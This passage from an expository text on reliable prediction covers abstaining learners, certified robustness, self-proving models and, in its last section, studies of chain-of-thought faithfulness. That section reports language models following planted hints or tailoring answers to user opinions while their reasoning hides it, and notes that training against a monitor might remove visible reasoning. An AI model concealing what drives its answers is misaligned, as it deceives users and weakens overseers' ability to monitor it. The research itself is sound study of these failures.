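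The system can give a wrong answer if the family of rules chosen in the first step leaves out the true rule. Suppose the developers of the system for the earlier hospital, which refers patients if blood test A or B is positive, consider only the rules "refer if A is positive" and "refer if B is positive". Their data contain a patient with two negative results, who was not referred, and one with only A positive, who was. Only the rule about A fits both cases, so the system follows it and wrongly advises against referring the next patient, who has only B positive. If the family had also included the true rule, both that rule and the rule about A would have fit the data. Their predictions for this patient would have differed, so the system would have abstained.

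### Adding and subtracting questions

The four assignments agree about "area of Ohio" because each query is the sum of what its words contribute, so we can add and subtract whole examples:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{area of Ohio} &= \text{cities in Ohio} - \text{cities in Iowa} + \text{area of Iowa}\\
&\to (\text{CITY}+\text{OH}) - (\text{CITY}+\text{IA}) + (\text{AREA}+\text{IA}) = \text{AREA}+\text{OH}
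\end{aligned}$$

A realistic vocabulary has too many consistent assignments to compare one by one. Khani and colleagues solve this by letting words contribute fractions of a symbol. In the example, "area" contributes a share *a* of AREA and "of" contributes the remaining 1 − *a*, while "cities" contributes a share *c* of CITY and "in" contributes 1 − *c*. Any *a* and *c* between 0 and 1 fit the data, so the consistent models form a square. The program picks one point well inside it, say *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, and a second at random nearby, say *a* = 0.62 and *c* = 0.41. For "area of Ohio", both models give one AREA, since *a* + (1 − *a*) = 1. For "area in Ohio", one gives 0.5 of AREA and the other 0.62, so the program abstains.

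Two models are enough because, if the consistent models disagree about a question, those that agree with the first model lie on a single line through the square. A second model chosen at random has zero probability of landing on that line. The same argument works with more words and more dimensions. Allowing fractions enlarges the set of consistent models, which may cause extra abstentions but can't cause a wrong answer.

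Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a collection of 880 questions paired with queries, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. They report 100% precision, meaning that every answer the system gave was correct. It recovered the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and the full query for 59%. The best system at the time, which had no such guarantee, got 91.1% right.

The theorem doesn't explain the perfect score, because real questions break its assumptions. For example, "largest" means "longest" for rivers but "biggest" for cities. The researchers therefore used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words and removed training examples that still didn't fit. The score is better treated as a test result, and about 165 full queries without a mistake would support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1.8% on similar questions.

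### Reliable and useful learners

The version space is the set of all models in a family that fit the data, a term from Tom Mitchell's work in the 1970s. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used version spaces to build programs that answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They called a program reliable if its "Yes" and "No" are never wrong. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable too, so they also required the program to be useful, meaning that with high probability over the training examples, it answers "I don't know" in only a small share of cases.

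Their example was a simplified tax rule about who counts as a dependent. A teacher breaks the rule into small parts, such as "under 19 or in college", and gives examples of one part at a time. For each part, the learner keeps every short formula that fits the examples. It learns the next part only from examples on which the formulas for each earlier part agree, because on those it can be sure of the earlier parts' values. The finished program may abstain on a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents have all died, but it won't misclassify her.

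El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions more generally. A selective classifier has two parts, a classifier *f* and a selector *g*, where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{answer rate} = \Pr\big(g(X)=1\big), \qquad \text{selective error} = \Pr\big(f(X)\neq Y \mid g(X)=1\big)$$

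Papers on this topic call the answer rate "coverage", which means something else in conformal prediction. Requiring unanimity fixes the selective error at zero, whatever answer rate results.

### How often must the learner abstain?

Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood value is above some unknown cutoff. In the training data, the highest value among healthy people is 4.1 and the lowest among ill people is 4.6. Every cutoff consistent with the data lies between these values, so the learner abstains only on new patients in that gap. A new patient falls in the gap only if she has the highest value of all the healthy people, herself included, or the lowest of all the ill. With 999 training patients, she is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that the learner abstains is at most 2/1,000, or 0.2%.

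The same learner becomes useless if the family of rules is slightly richer. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers rules in which the positive cases can lie in more than one range. Suppose illness can occur in up to two ranges of the blood value, but one range is so rare that no training patient comes from it. That range could lie between the values of any two neighbouring healthy patients, however close they are. What looks like one range in the data could also be two ranges with a narrow gap between them. The rules consistent with the data therefore disagree about every value that isn't in it, and the learner must abstain on all of those values, even after a million patients. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, also point out that this can happen when the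 new cases come from the same source as the training cases.

The two examples differ in their star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which some rule in the family can be replaced by another that changes the answer on any chosen input but on no others in the set. For cutoffs it is 2, because only the nearest case on each side of the cutoff can change alone. For ranges it is infinite, because a tiny range can always change a single case. Goel and colleagues cite a theorem that, in the worst case, the expected number of abstentions grows more slowly than the number of cases only if the star number is finite.

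A learner can do much better if it is allowed a few mistakes. In the example with two ranges, the learner can call a patient healthy if her nearest neighbours on both sides are healthy, call her ill if both are ill, and abstain otherwise. Each mistake reveals a range or a gap that the data had not shown, so the learner can make at most two mistakes, however many patients it sees.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes the same trade-off for any finite family of rules, when the learner sees the right answer after each case. With a million rules, a learner that answers only when all the remaining rules agree may abstain 999,999 times, because each abstention might eliminate only one rule. If we allow one mistake, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining rules unless more than 1,000 rules disagree with it. Each abstention then eliminates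 more than 1,000 rules, so there are fewer than 1,000 abstentions before the first mistake. After the mistake, at most 1,000 rules remain, and the learner can then answer only when they all agree. It abstains fewer than 2,000 times in total. If we allow two mistakes, the limit is 300.

### Corrupted data and changed inputs

Unanimity as described so far no longer guarantees a correct answer if even one training label is wrong, because that label can eliminate the true rule. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) attach a tolerance η to each answer. The answer is correct if the true rule is in the family and at most a fraction η of the training data is corrupted, even if an attacker chose the corruptions to cause a mistake about this particular patient.

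To allow for corrupt training data, the learner keeps every rule that is wrong on at most a share η of the data. If the corruption stays within η, the true rule is among them. The learner then reports the largest η at which all these rules agree about a new patient. Suppose a cutoff on a blood value fits all 1,000 training patients, with the ill above it and the healthy below, and 31 of the ill have lower values than the new patient. Any rule that calls her healthy must put its cutoff above her value and so misclassify those 31. Her diagnosis of "ill" therefore holds as long as at most 30 of the 1,000 cases are corrupt, a tolerance of 3%. The tolerance is lower for a patient closer to the cutoff.

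Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more. If two rules disagree about the patient but differ on only a few training cases, an attacker can relabel half of those cases so that nobody can tell which rule was the original. In one idealised setting, where a straight boundary separates two classes and the nine features are spread evenly, the learner can still answer more than 80% of cases when 1% of a large training set is corrupt. Earlier work had certified only that a limited attack could not change a prediction, a standard that a model calling everyone healthy would meet for every patient.

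The input can also be wrong. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, give each answer a radius, and the answer remains correct if the true input is less than that radius away from the recorded one. In the first blood-value example, every consistent rule calls people above 4.6 ill, so a patient with a recorded value of 5.0 is ill even if the laboratory was off by almost 0.4.

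The guarantee also survives distribution shift. The proof does not depend on where new patients come from, so a hospital in another country would get correct answers too, provided the same rule holds there. It might get fewer answers if many of its patients have blood values between 4.1 and 4.6. Under shift, conformal prediction sets can start missing the true class without warning, whereas this learner abstains more often, which staff can see. The guarantee fails if the new hospital measures the blood value on a different scale, because the old rule is no longer true there.

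### Inputs from an adversary

Goel and colleagues study a harder situation, in which an adversary inserts any number of strange inputs into a stream of ordinary cases. The learner is never told which inputs were inserted, although it may learn the right answer after each case. Every mistake counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the case was ordinary.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, largely settled how well a learner can do here. Their results depend on the family's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For one cutoff *d* is 1, and for two ranges it is 4. If the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed, then over *T* cases it can ensure that

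$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \text{expected needless abstentions} \le 2$$

For two ranges and a million cases, that means at most 192 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary inserted. This limit no longer depends on the star number, because the learner is allowed to be wrong occasionally.

If the learner doesn't know the distribution, it does much worse. If the adversary has to choose the inserted inputs in advance, the learner can keep mistakes to around *T*<sup>α</sup> and needless abstentions to around *dT*<sup>1−α</sup>, for any α from 0 up to 1. With α at one half, a million cases would lead to on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 1,000*d* needless abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) had reached only about *T*<sup>3/4</sup> for both, or roughly 32,000 in a million cases. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for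 some families no learner can beat the new trade-off by more than a constant factor.

### Deep networks

For a deep neural network, the premise of unanimity, that the true rule is in the family of models considered, is either useless or doubtful. Large networks can memorise almost any labels, as they did when researchers shuffled the labels of training images. So for nearly any new photograph, there are two networks that fit all the training data equally well, but one labels the photograph a wolf and the other a husky. The true rule may well be in such a large family, but the learner would abstain on almost everything.

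Developers can shrink the family of models by requiring, for example, that a model's score change only at a limited rate. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) combines agreement with a limit of this kind. If the models must give every ill training patient a score well above the threshold for "ill", they all classify anyone close enough to such a patient as ill. However, the developers must assume that the limit holds for the disease itself. The training data can disprove this assumption, if no model in the family fits them, but can't prove it.

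Often there is no true rule, because patients with identical records have different outcomes. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) describes a version for such data. It guarantees only that each answer matches that of the best model in the family, and that model may be wrong about the patient.

Training ten networks and answering only when they agree doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, though disagreement among near-optimal models is a good reason to doubt it. Ten networks trained on the photographs in which every wolf stood in snow would probably all learn to detect snow, and would agree that a husky in snow is a wolf. Khani and colleagues needed only two models, but they drew one at random from a set whose shape they knew, and training doesn't sample networks that way. In 2023, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues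 still considered it an open question how to carry out the full procedure efficiently for neural networks.

### Limiting the error rate among answered cases

In practice, developers of deep networks usually settle for a statistical promise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from a trained network and a confidence score, and looks for a threshold above which the network may answer. With high probability over the data used to choose the threshold, the error rate among answered cases must stay below a chosen limit *r*:

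$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\big(f(X)\neq Y \mid g(X)=1\big) \le r\Big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Suppose a hospital fixes a threshold in advance and tries it on 1,000 new labelled cases. The network answers 600 of them and gets 6 wrong. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the error rate among answered cases is below about 2%. This guarantee needs no assumption about a true rule, but future cases must come from the same source as the test cases.

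How many cases such a system can answer depends largely on whether its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A network that is right about 900 of 1,000 patients could answer those 900 without a mistake if its 100 errors had the lowest confidence scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives four reasons why real systems fall short of this ideal: noise in the labels, limits of the model, errors in the ranking, and too few cases for setting the threshold.

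### Who gets "don't know"

The learner tends to abstain more often on people it has little data about. Suppose two groups have different cutoffs for the same blood value, and the training data contain 999 people from one group and 19 from the other. By the earlier calculation, the learner may abstain on up to 0.2% of the larger group and up to 10% of the smaller. None of its answers are wrong, but people in the smaller group may have to wait for a doctor 50 times as often.

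The statistical version limits only the average error rate among answered cases, so the smaller group can also have a much higher error rate than the larger one. Abstaining on more of the smaller group might prevent some of those errors, but would mean more waiting. Kalai and Kanade note that abstention can reduce inaccuracy for marginal groups or be a source of unfairness, and they warn against using it as an excuse not to collect representative data.

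Abstention can also hide discrimination. Rabanser showed that a provider can train a model to appear uncertain about chosen people while keeping its accuracy high. A bank could use such a model to leave certain applicants waiting indefinitely without formally refusing them. The model might report 60% confidence in answers about those applicants that are right 95% of the time. An examiner can detect this underconfidence by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on cases with known answers. Rabanser combines that check with a cryptographic proof that the bank uses the model the examiner tested. The examiner will still miss the manipulation if her test cases include nobody like the people it targets.

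## What can be proved about one prediction?

The hospital's first model refers a patient to a specialist if blood test A or blood test B is positive. For a patient who is positive on both, we can prove that the model would still refer her if either result alone changed. We can also prove that her positive result on A is enough for a referral, whatever B shows. But we can't prove from the model alone that she needs a specialist.

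We might try to prove three different claims about a prediction: that the output stays the same for every nearby input, that certain features alone fix the output, or that the output is correct. The first two concern only the model. A model that labels every patient healthy satisfies both for all patients, including those who are sick. To prove that an output is correct, we also need a definition of the right answer and a way to check the output against it, and both must come from outside the model.

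### Small changes to the input

An attacker can usually alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees the difference, yet a classifier assigns it to another class. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out, stronger attacks later defeated most of the training methods that were supposed to prevent this. A robustness certificate rules out all attacks of a certain size, including those nobody has invented yet. It is a proof that the class stays the same within some distance *r* of the input *x*:

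$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le r$$

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a photograph, a distance of 1 allows a change of the full 255 levels of brightness in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. For a diagnosis based on blood values, the same kind of certificate could cover every value within the laboratory's margin of error, not just the few that a doctor tries.

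Exact verification either finds a change to the input that alters the class or proves that there is none. In many networks, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a weighted sum, and a standard program can find the worst input for that pattern. But 20 units have about a million possible patterns, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs can rule out many patterns at once, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and even those networks needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes most formal verification as limited to models much smaller than those in use.

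Conservative methods are faster, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe prediction. One of them uses the limit, discussed earlier, on how fast the model's score can change. It multiplies the limits of the layers to get a limit for the whole network. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 430,000, and the certified radius is too small to be useful.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this with a network built entirely from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. The limit is then 1, however many layers the network has. The largest network has two billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It classified 41.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and for 22.4% it was both correct and certified at radius 1. A version trained for a much smaller radius, about 0.14, classified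 57.0% correctly and was both correct and certified at that radius for 41.2%.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certify much larger networks by not analysing the network at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, turns any classifier into a new one that decides by a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
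2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Output the class that wins the most votes.

Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and *p<sub>B</sub>* the probability for the runner-up. The vote has the same winner for every input closer than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. It is 2.326 for 0.99 and −2.326 for 0.01. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

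The formula comes from working out how quickly an attacker could change the vote. The original classifier assigns some region of inputs to class A, and we know only that 99% of the noisy copies fall in that region. The worst case is a region with a flat edge perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the photograph, because the copies then leave the region as fast as possible. For 99% of the copies to be inside, the edge must be 2.326 standard deviations from the photograph, which is 1.16 when σ is 0.5. Until the photograph reaches the edge, more than half of its copies are still inside, so A still wins. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius, since the edge might be flat.

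Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for *p<sub>A</sub>*. Although the theorem is certain, each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on this estimate. Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, we can conclude only that *p<sub>A</sub>* is above about 0.99993, so with noise of 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.9. The program also abstains when the vote is close, so an attacker who can't cause a wrong answer may still be able to prevent any answer by altering a photograph until the vote is nearly tied.

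Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly and certifies out to a given radius. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, improved it by training a network to treat a photograph and its noisy copies alike. These are results for ImageNet, with times measured on different hardware:

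| Method | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 100,000 copies | 49% | 37% | 110 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller network, 10,000 copies | 62.6% | 45.2% | 6 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, larger network, 100,000 copies | 64.0% | 51.2% | 101 seconds |

These figures are much higher than the 22.4% for Hu's network, but unlike that network's certificates, those from smoothing have a 0.1% chance of error and require thousands of runs. Smoothing is getting faster, however. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise spreads through an approximation of the network, and reports producing certificates nearly ten times as fast.

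More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report that an existing system got 74.4% of ImageNet photographs right with noise of 0.5, but certified none at radius 2. With noise of 1.0, it certified 24.0% at that radius but got only 56.0% right. They use a second smoothed model to choose the noise for each photograph. The certificate then holds within the distance where both the choice of noise and the final vote provably stay the same. This method got 74.0% right and certified 17.0% at radius 2. On smaller images, it raised the time for each certificate from 14 to 23 seconds.

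A certificate is useful only if the changes that worry us fit inside its radius. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Brightening all of them by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the photograph by a distance of 1.52. The certificate in the worked example has a radius of 1.16, so it doesn't cover this change, although the predicted class may well stay the same. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Certified robustness doesn't make a prediction correct either. If 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph of an acoustic guitar get the label "electric guitar", the wrong label gets the same radius as the right one would with 99%.

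### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take, and from which we can't remove any feature without losing this property. If *S* is the set, then

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

An anchor has to meet this condition only for most of the altered inputs a program generates, while a sufficient reason has to meet it for every possible input.

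We can find one by hand for the short rule list that predicts arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Suppose a 19-year-old man has five prior offences, so the list predicts arrest. We start with all three features and try to release them one at a time:

1. Release his sex. A 19-year-old woman with five offences would get the same prediction, so we can leave sex out.
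2. Release his age as well. Anyone with five offences gets the same prediction, so we can leave age out too.
3. Release the number of offences. A 40-year-old with none would get the opposite prediction, so we have to keep it.

His five offences are therefore a sufficient reason. But if we release the offences first, every 19-year-old man still gets the same prediction, and we then have to keep both his age and his sex. Together these are also a sufficient reason, though not the smallest. A court that wanted to avoid mentioning his sex could truthfully cite only the offences, just as a bank can choose among several true explanations of a refusal.

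Releasing features one at a time takes one check per feature, but finding the smallest reason may mean comparing a huge number of feature sets. With 20 features, there are about a million. Each check on a neural network is also difficult, because it requires exact verification with the released features free to take any value, not just values near the original. A network can encode a logic puzzle so that some input changes its output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No known method solves all such puzzles in a time that grows only moderately with their size.

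The search therefore can't handle larger networks than exact verification can, unless we accept a less precise result. If we use a conservative method and keep every feature that it can't prove unnecessary, the remaining features still fix the output, but there may be far too many of them. For example, the certificate with radius 1.16 would let at most five of the photograph's 150,528 colour values vary freely. Each value lies between 0 and 1 and can always move by at least 0.5, so letting six vary could move the photograph by more than 1.2. The explanation would then have to list at least 150,523 values, which is too many to be useful.

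One could prove a weaker guarantee by letting the released pixels change only slightly. The search would be easier, but the result would hold only for photographs almost identical to the original, so we would learn little from it about what the model looks for in general.

### Answers that come with a proof

*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) describes self-proving models, which are trained to prove that their answers are correct. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The user doesn't have to trust the model, because a verifier checks the proof. The verifier is a short program that a person has written and analysed.

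Suppose a model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. As its proof, it supplies the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

1. Does 53 divide both numbers? It does, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. Do the numbers in the proof combine 212 and 159 into 53? They do, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so it can't be larger than 53. Checking the answer doesn't require searching for divisors or knowing how the model produced it. An answer of 51 would have failed the first check. An answer of 1 would have passed it, but no proof could pass the second check, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

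A verifier must have two properties. Completeness means that there is an honest prover, a source of proofs, that can convince it of the right answer to every question. Soundness means that nobody can convince it of a wrong one, except with some small probability *s*:

$$\Pr\big[\text{verifier accepts } y\big] \le s \quad \text{for every input } x,\ \text{every wrong answer } y \text{ and every prover}$$

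For greatest common divisors, *s* is zero. In other cases the verifier asks the prover questions, and *s* is the chance of a lucky guess. For example, a colour-blind woman can test a friend's claim that two balls have different colours. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

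Soundness doesn't depend on the training data or on where the inputs come from. If a self-proving model is used in a setting where it makes more mistakes, the verifier rejects more of its answers. The unanimity principle offers similar protection, but it needs an assumption about the true rule. A self-proving model instead needs the assumption that the verifier is sound, which people can prove once and for all if the verifier is a short program.

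The model's own success is measured only on average. Amit and colleagues define its verifiability as the probability, over inputs drawn from some source, that it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it. Training can raise this probability, but a user can't know in advance whether the model will succeed on her question. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can also be much higher than *s*. Suppose *s* is 1% and a poor model answers 10,000 questions, gets 100 right and proves all 100. The verifier might also accept 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so about half of the accepted answers would be wrong. If *s* is one in a million, we should expect the verifier to accept about 0.01 wrong answers.

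To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters to find greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

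In the practice stage, the model wrote its own proofs, and training reinforced those that the verifier accepted. That run took more than a month, while runs with intermediate steps from Euclid's method for finding greatest common divisors took about 75 minutes each. The models also proved answers for numbers that needed more steps than their training examples showed, so they did more than copy those steps.

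The first model was right most often, but a user could not tell which of its answers were wrong. The last model was slightly less accurate, but its user could be certain for 96.0% of the questions. A rejection doesn't mean the answer is wrong. The second model gave the correct answer without a proof for at least 38% of the questions.

The experiment is a demonstration, because any computer can find the greatest common divisor of two small numbers without a neural network. Each task also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. The approach is worthwhile for questions whose answers are much harder to find than to check.

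### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was such a question. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. At one line per second for eight hours a day, reading it would take about 590 days.

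The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone posted a 76,000-line version on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed both.

This trust rests on the program that checks the steps, which is far smaller than the proof, rather than on Claude's record in mathematics or an account of how it found the proof. People still have to read the final statement and its definitions to make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions. That takes expertise, but very little reading compared with 17 million lines.

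In Hempel's terms, the check is a conclusive reason to believe the hypothesis, but it may not explain why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians who want that explanation still have a reason to study the proof.

Sun and colleagues had the theorems behind their robustness certificates formalised in Lean. The formalisation guards against mistakes in the theorems, but not against bugs in the program that draws the noise and counts the votes.

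### Which predictions have a verifier?

Paradise (2026), in the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, cites a 1990 theorem that a fast verifier can check the answer to any question a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The verifier does this by questioning a more powerful but untrusted prover. But the theorem applies only to precisely defined questions, and Paradise notes that in machine learning we may not know the true function at all, only examples of its inputs and outputs.

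Whether a pneumonia patient will be alive in a month has a definite answer, but nothing available today determines that answer in a way that a program could check, and a larger computer wouldn't help. The doctor has to decide before the outcome is known, and her decision may change it. If she sends a patient to intensive care because the predicted risk is high, the patient's survival doesn't show that the prediction was wrong.

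Other high-stakes predictions have the same problem. Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast within days, but only after people have decided whether to leave. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a court that keeps someone in prison can't observe what they would have done if released.

A diagnosis is easier to check, because the disease is already present. A model may classify a mole as a melanoma from a photograph, and a pathologist can then examine a tissue sample. This second test serves as the verifier, though it can also be wrong and requires cutting out the mole. If doctors take samples only when the model indicates cancer, the test reveals false alarms but not missed melanomas, because nobody checks the moles classified as harmless.

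Some decisions are correct by definition if they follow a rule, and we can prove such decisions correct. The bank can prove that 28 − 6 − 4 = 18 and that 18 is below its threshold of 20. A tax office can prove that it applied the rule for dependents to the facts on a form. But such a proof takes the facts as given. The verifier would accept the bank's calculation even though one of the late payments on the loan applicant's record belongs to somebody else.

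Some tasks fall between these cases because people can judge them but not define them precisely, such as checking whether a program matches a written description. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers for these tasks that are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Developers can train such a verifier to make few mistakes on average, or to do as well as possible on the example it handles worst. Either way, they have to estimate its soundness on new cases, and a prover that is better at the task may find cases where the verifier fails. The same difficulty arises when language models check each other's answers.

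## Do explanations and guarantees work for language models?

A classifier that predicts whether a pneumonia patient will die has two possible outputs, whereas a language model asked about the same patient can write anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-word answers, many of which mean the same thing, so nobody can list the candidates for a prediction set. One answer may also contain several statements, some true and some false. But unlike the earlier models, a language model can give a reason for its answer.

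Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may help produce the answer, as it seems to have done for GPT-4 in the radiology experiment. Reasons given after the answer can't have helped produce it, but they may still correctly describe what it depended on. Both kinds of explanation are usually plausible, but they may not be faithful.

### Planting a cue

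A common test adds a cue to the question and checks whether the model admits to using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

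Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they found that hints, such as an answer suggested by an expert, changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention the hints. In 2025 Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when hints had changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure of under 20% for the same study.

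Young tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 10,276 changed answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% by model. The rate was 79.4% for hints from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% for hints about the model's own supposed earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was looser. A different way of judging the same cases raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

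A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by keeping answers open-ended so a guess is unlikely to match. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, instead subtract how often the model picks the hinted answer without the hint. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer.

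The simple hint stated the wrong answer in a tag next to the question. Every model followed it more often than chance would explain, and often without saying so. This concealed following exceeded the chance rate by 3 percentage points for the most open models and by 38 for GPT-5.5. Models had to work out other hints, such as one that gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with A counting as 0, B as 1 and so on. With X as 23 and D as 3, the sum is 26, and the remainder after dividing by 4 is 2, which stands for C. For most models, concealed following of such hints fell close to the chance rate. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but almost always did the calculation openly.

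One explanation is that a model has to write out any calculation it can't do otherwise, which lets a reader see it. But the models usually wrote out the calculation even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this seems to be a tendency that training against a monitor might remove. The result is also less reassuring for the faults discussed earlier in image classifiers, because a hospital tag on an X-ray resembles the simple hint in that using it takes no calculation.

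In practice, cues often arrive in documents that a model looks up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a user's opinions, either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup. They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those opinions, which is a stricter standard than mentioning them. If answers follow the user's opinion in a share *c* of cases, and the reasoning records the decision in a share *v* of those, then

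$$\text{unrecorded tailoring} = c\,(1-v)$$

When *c* is 50% and *v* is 60%, one answer in five is tailored without a record. For every model, *v* was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the cue came from a lookup. It was also lower when the model had to infer the opinion from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

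Most users read only the final answer, which often leaves out hints that the reasoning mentions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A word search is a crude measure, but the words appeared only in the answer in just 0.5% of cases.

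If a model acknowledges every planted hint, that shows only that it discloses those hints. A reader can't tell from its reasoning whether it leaves out an influence that nobody tested for, just as an engineer can't use a saliency map to find an unknown cue.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

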